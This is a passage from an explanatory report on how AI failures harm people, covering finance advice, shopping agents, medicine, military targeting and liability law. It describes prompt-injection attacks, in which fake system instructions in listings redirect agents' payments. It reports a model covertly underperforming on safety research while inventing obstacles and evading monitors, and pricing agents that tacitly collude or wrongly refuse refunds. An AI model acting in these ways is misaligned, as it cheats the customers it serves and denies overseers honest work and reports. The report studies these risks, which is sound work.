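The advice also differed by gender. Simulated savers whose questions came from men had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those whose questions came from women, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that men hold more shares. On savings of $400,000, that would be $20,000. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the questions were identical except for the stated gender.

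*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a smaller University of Georgia study that gave seven chatbots three invented cases. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. The researchers did not think this advice was necessarily wrong, and one suggested that it might reflect an expectation that some people take longer to find a new job. Even so, a woman who follows it and keeps an extra $10,000 in cash gives up whatever she could have earned by investing that money. Choukhmane and colleagues found that stating a person's race had almost no effect, so this kind of bias may vary between models or questions.

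The simulation assumes that people follow the advice for decades, which few will. It also doesn't test whether a particular tax rule or savings rate is right, so it doesn't contradict Saturn's results. Human advisers can also be expensive, have conflicts of interest or give poor advice, as Choukhmane and colleagues point out. Someone with no savings plan may gain more from being told to "build up a buffer and buy a diversified fund" than they lose from the occasional wrong figure. General advice like this doesn't help the traveller with the heart condition, who needed one specific fact.

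### Letting an agent do the shopping

An AI agent can make a purchase based on a wrong answer. Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). A user can ask it to find a present, then close the app while it compares the options. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, became able to pay in November through ChatGPT Wallet, which was initially available to American Pro subscribers.

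These products use accounts that their users have chosen to connect, and ask for approval before paying. The OpenAI test agent, by contrast, spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already saved a card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and keeps the card details hidden from the agent. The user sees the items and the total, then approves them with a step such as a fingerprint or face scan.

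Approval protects well against purchases that are obviously wrong, such as 40 kettles instead of one, but less well against a poor choice that looks reasonable. If the agent picks a £40 kettle and never contacts the shop selling the same one for £30, nothing on the approval screen will look wrong. People may also stop reading the screen carefully after the first 50 purchases, which is another example of automation bias.

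The protection may change. OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Some retailers have banned agents from their sites, and most consumers say they don't trust AI to spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

### What went wrong in a simulated market

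Microsoft researchers built an artificial market to find out how well AI agents shop (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). In the main version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 acted for businesses. If a customer wanted crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, for example, the customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay.

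The researchers scored each purchase by what it was worth to the customer minus the price. They set the value of a suitable meal at twice its average price, and an unsuitable one at zero. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a restaurant that met every requirement and charged $10 would leave the customer $12 better off ($22 − $10). One that charged $8 but had no live music would leave the customer $8 worse off. Real diners might be less strict about the music, so this scoring exaggerates some losses.

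When the agents received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the better models still did better than they would have by choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they asked about things a price list leaves out, such as parking or live music.

The agents did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

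Depending on the model and the market, agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. This costs customers money only when a later offer is better. Suppose three shops offer the same kettle for £40, £36 and £30, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that always takes the first offer pays an average of £35.33, about £5 more than it needed to. If the most expensive shop then installs faster software and always replies first, every customer whose agent takes the first offer overpays by £10. The cheapest shop loses those sales, even though it may not use AI itself.

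Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. That seems right, because the agents were told to find the best deal and did it badly. The study used models from 2025 and imaginary customers, so its results are not error rates for Dots or Muse. They do suggest that, before approving a large purchase, a shopper should ask the agent how many offers it compared.

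### Instructions hidden in a shop's listing

A dishonest seller can use prompt injection, which means placing text on a web page that an AI agent may treat as an instruction. The agent's language model receives its user's request and the text of the page together, as one sequence of words. Developers train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat the page as information, but if a sentence on the page looks enough like an instruction, the model may follow it without recognising, as a person would, that it came from the seller.

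The Microsoft researchers tried this by adding false text to some businesses' descriptions. One version included a fake end to the description, followed by a fake system instruction telling agents always to choose that restaurant. A stronger version used a fake emergency notice saying that a named rival had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, such text often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted it almost completely, and GPT-4.1 mostly did. Ordinary deceptions, including fake awards and invented reviews, also worked on some of the weaker models.

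In these cases a person is to blame for the harm, but a better safeguard could have prevented it. More familiar frauds, such as using AI to imitate a relative's voice or write a convincing fake email from a bank, are simpler misuse. They can cause serious losses, but those losses shouldn't be counted in the cost of AI failures.

### When sellers use agents too

Customers can also lose money when a shop's own AI agent goes too far in promoting the shop's interests. In the Microsoft experiment, the selling agents answered questions and made offers, but the researchers wrote the fake awards and scare stories. The experiment therefore shows that some buying agents can be misled by such claims, but not that selling agents would invent them.

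A badly chosen target could, however, encourage an agent to treat customers badly. For example, a shop might judge its customer service agent by monthly profit. If the agent refuses 100 customers the £30 refunds they are entitled to, and 60 of them give up, the shop keeps £1,800 of its customers' money. Unless the target also counts wrongly refused refunds, the refusals improve the agent's score. A grader that rewards an agent for getting past a website's security has the same problem.

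Prices are a subtler problem, because two agents might keep them high without anyone telling them to. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of AI agents colluded. An invented example shows how this can happen without any agreement. Two online shops buy the same kettle for £20 and share 100 customers a day equally:

| | Price | Each shop's daily profit | Total paid by customers each day |
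|---|---|---|---|
| The shops compete | £22 | £100 | £2,200 |
| Both keep prices high | £36 | £800 | £3,600 |

Suppose both shops start at £36, and each has an agent told only to earn as much as possible over the next 30 days. If one agent cuts its price to £34, it wins all 100 customers and makes £1,400 that day. But the other agent responds, and the price war brings both shops down to £22 for the remaining 29 days. The agent that started it earns £4,300 over the month. If it had kept its price at £36, it would have earned £24,000.

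Both agents can work this out, so neither cuts its price. Each customer pays £14 more than in a competitive market, and together customers lose £1,400 a day. Someone willing to pay at most £30 goes without a kettle, and sales records would not show that loss. A third shop could break the arrangement by charging less. A customer's agent could also break it by searching widely, but not if it takes the first offer.

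Whether this is misalignment depends on what the shop's owner wanted. If the owner is happy with the extra profit, the agent is working as intended, at the customers' expense. It is misaligned with the owner as well if the owner told it to compete fairly and it kept prices high anyway. The customer pays £36 in either case and can't tell which one happened.

### Many savers, the same advice

Millions of people now ask a small number of models what to do with their money, and the models often give similar advice. All seven chatbots in the Georgia study recommended that retired people withdraw 4% of their savings a year. Choukhmane and colleagues got broadly similar results from GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model and one of Google's.

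Giving many people the same advice is harmless when the advice is good and they act on it at different times, but it could matter more in a financial scare. GPT-5.2 recommended holding fewer shares when people mentioned worries about the economy, which is reasonable advice for one person. But if 5 million people with $40,000 each in shares asked in the same week, and all moved a tenth of that into cash, they would sell $20 billion of shares. The sales could push prices down, frighten more people into asking for advice, and reduce the savings of people who had never consulted a chatbot. Markets can react quickly to a scare, as they did to the fake Pentagon photograph.

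Other factors would make a rush less likely. GPT-5.2 generally favoured diversified funds and let people's investments drift with the market instead of telling them to trade, and many people ignore advice. The simulation can't show which effect would be stronger because it used historical American market returns, so its savers could all sell at once without moving the price.

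## Why does the same failure do more harm in a hospital, court or bank?

Mistakes in hospitals, courts and banks usually cost more than mistakes elsewhere and are harder to undo. Professional checks stop many of them, but seldom enough to make up for the difference. A simple formula shows how the factors combine:

expected harm = number of decisions × failure rate × share of failures not caught × loss per uncaught failure

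Suppose a model recommends films for a streaming service and suggests drug doses for a group of hospitals, and gets 1% of each wrong. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Film recommendation | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failures not caught | 50% | 10% |
| Average loss per uncaught failure | £3 | £20,000 |
| Expected harm | £15,000 | £20 million |

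Viewers catch half of bad film recommendations by switching the film off, while pharmacists and nurses catch nine out of ten wrong doses. The wrong doses still do about 1,300 times as much harm. Staff would have to catch all but about one in 13,000 wrong doses to make the harm equal.

Systems that do less harm per mistake usually make more decisions. A large streaming service, for example, makes far more recommendations than a hospital writes prescriptions. But it would need to make about 1.3 billion recommendations to do £20 million of harm, and that harm would be wasted evenings. The £20,000 is an average across wrong doses, most of which do no lasting damage and a few of which kill the patient.

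Delay in correcting a mistake can add to the harm. If a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account and takes a week to unfreeze it, she may miss a rent payment. Someone who is wrongly convicted may spend time in prison before an appeal court overturns the conviction.

The formula can mislead people who treat its factors as independent, because a more reliable model may make its users less careful. If a new model halves the failure rate for drug doses to 0.5%, but staff come to trust it and miss 20% of its errors instead of 10%, the expected harm is still £20 million.

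### Do professionals catch the errors?

Professionals often miss errors, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to judge its answers critically. The researchers gave them six written cases with ChatGPT's suggested diagnoses, which the doctors were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

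Automation bias probably explains only part of that gap. The doctors in the comparison group received correct suggestions, so the others lost good advice as well as receiving bad advice. The researchers also planted errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by having 28 pathology experts estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, once alone and once with an AI tool. The tool improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgment because of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The tool analysed images and was not a frontier model.

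A hospital could therefore be right to adopt such a tool and still harm some patients whom its doctors would have diagnosed correctly on their own. If doctors wrote down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the hospital could at least see how often this happens.

### Poor work that looks like honest effort

A model's work is harder to check when the model holds back without making an obvious mistake. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some of the company's own safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model then completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research into making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed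 almost no gap.

This is misalignment, because the model did better once the purpose changed. Its worse performance was associated with its ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The performance gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

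In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. It bases this largely on tests in which it told the models to try to evade them. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

No published experiment shows the same thing happening in medicine or finance, so these examples are inferences. A model with doubts about defending someone accused of a repellent crime might search less thoroughly for helpful precedents, leaving the defendant with a weak brief that looks competent. A model might also do less thorough work for a debt collector or a tobacco company's pension fund. But OpenAI's tasks were about controlling AI, and a model may respond differently to that subject than to pensions.

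Nobody could detect such a gap by reading one brief. A law firm would have to give the model matched tasks with different descriptions. It would need about 490 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16%. Most firms and clinics could not run a test that large, so they depend on developers to run it and publish the result.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

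Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks among them would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

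The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

Shared errors weaken two popular safeguards. One is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer could easily be outvoted.

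The other safeguard is to have one model check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A hospital that buys a second AI system to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Correlation matters even when it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients. In one case, each has its own system, which fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. In the other, they all share one model, which fails everywhere at once on 1% of days:

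| | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 hospitals | 10 hospitals |
| Days with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Days with more than 50 failures | Practically none | 1%, or three or four days a year |
| Worst day in a typical year | About 20 hospitals | 1,000 hospitals |

The expected-harm formula gives the same result for both cases if the loss per failure is the same. In practice, each failure would do more harm when many happen at once. If 20 hospitals are in trouble, they can send patients to their neighbours, but if all 1,000 are, there is nowhere to send them. Similarly, when savers all sell on the same advice, each sale adds to the others' losses.

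Real hospitals would fall between these extremes, since they adapt models differently and see different patients. A shared model also has an advantage, because a failure in 1,000 places is hard to overlook and one correction can fix it everywhere.

Correlated errors can hurt one person as well as a whole system. If two banks' models each reject 1% of good borrowers and their errors are independent, both banks reject one good borrower in 10,000. If both banks use the same model and give it the same information, both reject one in 100.

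Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with job applications. They assumed that 20 employers with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have picked the same people.

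Some of those applicants were unsuitable, so the 20% is not a rate of unfair rejection. A shared model can also help the applicants who are hired, even when its errors shut the same people out everywhere. In the simulation, when each employer could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked better on average if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

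### Adapting a model to a profession

A hospital or bank may try to lower the failure rate by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples from its own field. But bad examples can cause harm well outside that field. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

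Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that models trained on these examples may recommend self-harm or express a desire to take over the world. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes examples of risky financial advice that look mild by comparison, including putting emergency savings into volatile investments and borrowing to speculate.

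*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest raised the honesty score above its original level, but at least a fifth of its answers to the other questions were still misaligned.

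One explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. Suppose every training example shows an adviser putting a patient at risk. The model could fit those examples by becoming worse at medicine, or by behaving like someone who doesn't care what happens to people. The second change would also affect its answers about marriage or politics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this kind of explanation, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open. It also cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, so the 40.7% is only a rough guide.

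*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes experiments that trained models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone preparing training data, because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

Training a model on ordinary professional data is probably much less dangerous than these experiments, where all the advice was bad. *Activation Oracles* mixed the bad examples with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one of its six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. A hospital's records should contain a much smaller share of bad examples. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which small amounts of harmless training data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so clean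 records are not a complete protection.

A bank that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it before and after on subjects unrelated to banking, and check that it still refuses harmful requests. If the bank tested only financial questions, it could see an improvement and miss a new fault elsewhere. To avoid the risks of fine-tuning, the bank could instead give the model the relevant rules with each question, although the model can still misread them.

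### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media, quoted by Egypt Independent, reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. US forces apparently believed they were hitting a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an initial investigation appeared to show that the US military had carried out the strike, and the cause was probably an intelligence error.

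The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. It helped the US and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The system also used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

Press reports disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) acknowledges, despite its headline, that these findings come from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased review. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

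Six months earlier, former military officials and other sources had blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base had probably been on a target list analysts compiled over many years. They had missed public information about the school and satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

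Both accounts could be partly right. People may have left an outdated entry in a database, and an AI-assisted process may then have carried it through to a strike before anyone questioned it. The evidence for outdated intelligence is stronger because it appears in nearly every account. The evidence for over-reliance on AI comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

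Nothing in these reports points to misalignment. The public does not know whether Maven recommended the school as a target or only displayed an existing entry, how long the last reviewer spent on it, or what role, if any, Claude had. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, The Next Web reported.

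Speed could matter even if people made the original mistake. A team that can spend an hour on each of 100 targets has only six minutes for each of 1,000. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, warned that reviewers have so little time that mistakes are inevitable. But slower, older systems have also failed. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

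The US military has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). More AI could help if it brings in independent information. Checking the target against a public map, as some targeting experts have proposed, might have revealed the school, but a second system reading the same old database would probably have repeated the error. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians.

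### Who can notice or contest an error?

The people at Minab had no chance to contest anything. Afterwards, families may be unable to find out whether AI contributed to a relative's death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in specific airstrikes.

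Civilian systems can be hard to trace too. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component looks up messages about deadlines and late nights, a second decides that this is a crisis, and a third writes a response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. A different company may run each component and see only its own part, so there may be no company that can explain how a passing remark led to the report, and the employee knows even less.

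To contest a mistake, a person has to know that AI was involved, recognise that the answer is wrong, and have the time and money to challenge it. A patient under anaesthetic can't do any of this, and a job applicant who hears nothing from 20 employers has no decision to appeal against. Even people who use a chatbot directly often can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, as shown in the trial that gave medical scenarios to members of the public.

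Harm falls more heavily on people who are less able to get a wrong decision overturned. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 1,000 borrowers who have financial advisers and 1,000 who don't. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second get the decision overturned, 200 people with advisers and 800 without them remain wrongly rejected. The overall rate of 50% hides this difference.

If the bank studies only the decisions that people successfully challenged, it will see 800 errors that affected people with advisers and 200 that affected people without them. It could then conclude that its model mainly fails people with advisers, and spend its money fixing errors that those customers could already get corrected.

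## Who pays when an AI system harms someone?

So far, victims have mostly borne the losses themselves. Some families have reached settlements with chatbot companies, and a Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled. But American courts are still deciding when the maker of a chatbot is liable for an injury. The European Union's rules become more favourable to victims on 9 December 2026, though they do little for people who lose only money.

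In a hypothetical case, a man in California asks his pharmacy's chatbot whether he can drive the morning after taking a new sleeping tablet. The chatbot, which the pharmacy bought from an AI developer, tells him he can. He falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist, whose medical bills and lost wages come to $400,000.

### Whom can the cyclist sue?

Her easiest claim is against the driver and doesn't involve AI. His motor insurer will pay up to the limit of his policy. If that limit is $100,000, she would have to seek the remaining $300,000 from the pharmacy, which deployed the chatbot, or the developer, which provided it.

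The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

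That reasoning would make it hard for the pharmacy to blame the chatbot as if it were a separate party. But unlike Moffatt, the cyclist was not a customer and had not relied on a chatbot's answer. A Canadian small-claims decision also doesn't bind a California court.

Victims often sue every company that had a part in the product. Fortune (2025) reported that Suzanne Adams' heirs sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Companies may in turn blame users. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user* reports that xAI is suing a user over images made with Grok, while the British MP Jess Asato and the city of Baltimore are suing xAI over what Grok generates.

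A jury can divide the blame among several parties. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, as Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, recounts in Tufts Now. In California, a defendant who is only partly to blame may have to pay all of a victim's medical bills and lost wages if the others at fault can't. A wealthy developer is therefore worth suing even if someone else, such as a driver or a pharmacy, was mostly at fault.

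### What the driver agreed to

The driver broke his arm in the crash and may also want to sue, but he probably accepted terms of service before he used the chatbot. Under such terms, users may agree not to rely on medical answers, to limit what the company owes them, or to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI cited its terms in response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents.

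Courts can refuse to enforce these terms if they are unfair, and children can usually cancel contracts. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' competition claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The cyclist didn't agree to any terms, so they can't limit her claim. The warnings the driver saw could still weaken her claim, because the companies could argue that he should have followed them. ChatGPT's warnings to the journalist similarly counted against Mark Walters, even though he never saw them.

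The lawsuits over the Connecticut murder-suicide may show how much it matters whether a victim used the AI system. The suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who used ChatGPT, is in federal court, and the suit over the death of his mother, who did not, is in state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Two courts may therefore consider the same conversations, one in a case about harm to a user and the other in a case about harm to a third party.

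### What the cyclist has to prove

To prove negligence, the cyclist would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win even if the chatbot's answer caused serious harm.

Under strict product liability, an injured person would not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In the Raine case, for example, the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But a court first has to accept that a chatbot is a product rather than a service or a form of speech.

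In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death go ahead. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) sets out the rulings in the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Conway held that the Character.AI app could count as a product, that the defendants owed a duty of care, and that Garcia could pursue Google as the maker of a component. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

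Conway's product ruling covers harm from defects in the app but not from "ideas or expressions within the app", a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Courts will find it hard to tell the two apart. The cyclist could blame the design of the pharmacy chatbot, which never asked which tablet the man had taken or when. The developer would reply that the chatbot's statement that he could drive caused her injury.

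Conway did not find that Character.AI had harmed anyone. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Other judges may disagree with Conway. In an earlier case, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, although it let negligence claims against them proceed.

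A duty of care is harder to establish when a user hurts someone deliberately, since American law doesn't usually make one party responsible for controlling another. California has made an exception for psychotherapists since 1976, when its supreme court ruled that they must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. The negligence claim that families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims brought against OpenAI (Michigan Public, 2026) depends on a court recognising a similar duty for the company.

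Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more suits around the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

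In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument looks weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities.

The cyclist's product claim would be much the same whether the chatbot was misaligned and told the driver what he wanted to hear, or had the wrong facts about the tablet. The difference could matter more in a negligence claim. Developers have known about sycophancy for years and can test for it, but they could more plausibly call a rare factual error unforeseeable. Misuse would change both claims, because if the driver had tricked the chatbot into approving the trip, the companies could put most of the blame on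 him.

### The evidence she needs

All the evidence for the cyclist's case belongs to other people. To prove it, she would need the driver's conversation, the version of the model that answered him and the pharmacy's instructions to it. Test results and earlier complaints might show that the companies already knew about the fault.

A court can order an AI company to hand over a user's chat logs. In a California harassment case, the judge told OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her ex-boyfriend's logs, Bloomberg Government reported. She alleges that he used ChatGPT to generate false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. The logs could show what he asked for and whether ChatGPT produced any of the false content without being asked.

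Even with the logs, causation is hard to prove. The cyclist has to show that the driver would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had answered correctly. Suppose 100 such drivers crash, and 70 of them would have driven anyway. The chatbot caused 30 of the crashes, but in any single case it probably made no difference, so all 100 claims could fail. If only 40 would have driven anyway, all 100 claims could succeed, including the 40 in which the answer changed nothing. In practice, courts look at evidence about the individual driver, and a message such as "I'll get the bus if you think I should" could decide the case.

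A claim can also fail because of the type of harm. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a court held that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. The cyclist's injuries would meet that requirement, but someone whom a chatbot had made dependent on it or talked out of his savings might have no product liability claim in New York.

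### Settlements don't set precedents

Several cases that might have answered these questions ended early. Conway refused to let the defendants in *Garcia* appeal immediately, and they agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling. The parties in *Montoya*, a Colorado family's suit against Character Technologies, also agreed in principle to settle that month. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case likewise left the underlying legal issue open.

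A settlement can pay a family years before a trial would, but it gives the next family no ruling to rely on. A company can also settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, which would make its legal position look stronger in published rulings than it is. The death cases against OpenAI in San Francisco may provide firmer answers. Families were still pursuing them at the start of December, according to KQED.

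### Does US law protect chatbots as it protects websites?

Since 1996, a federal law known as Section 230 has stopped courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what other people post on it. If a man on X falsely calls his neighbour a thief, she can sue him but usually not X. Lawfare explains that it is more complicated when X's own chatbot, Grok, writes the accusation.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it would not protect ChatGPT, because a company loses its protection if it helps to create the content (quoted in Reason). Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, also conclude that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that it does cover the AI tools that social media companies offer advertisers, because such a tool works the same way for everyone and its output depends on what the user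 asks for. This argument is reasonable when a fraudster requests a misleading advertisement, but much less so when someone asks an innocent question and the chatbot invents a crime.

The closest rulings of 2026 concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Facebook's generative AI had helped fraudsters build and polish advertisements for a stock scam. On 24 March, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim at such an early stage. The same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, which alleged only that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The plaintiffs still lost in the end, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

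Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026) see *Bouck* as part of a trend against applying Section 230 when a company's AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content. But the judge made no findings of fact, and the decision does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes.

No American court appears to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but the court in *Garcia* did not. Judge Conway put off deciding defences that treated the company as a publisher, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that AI companies have a reason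 not to press for a ruling, because they could also lose their constitutional protection if a court ruled that a chatbot's output was not speech at all.

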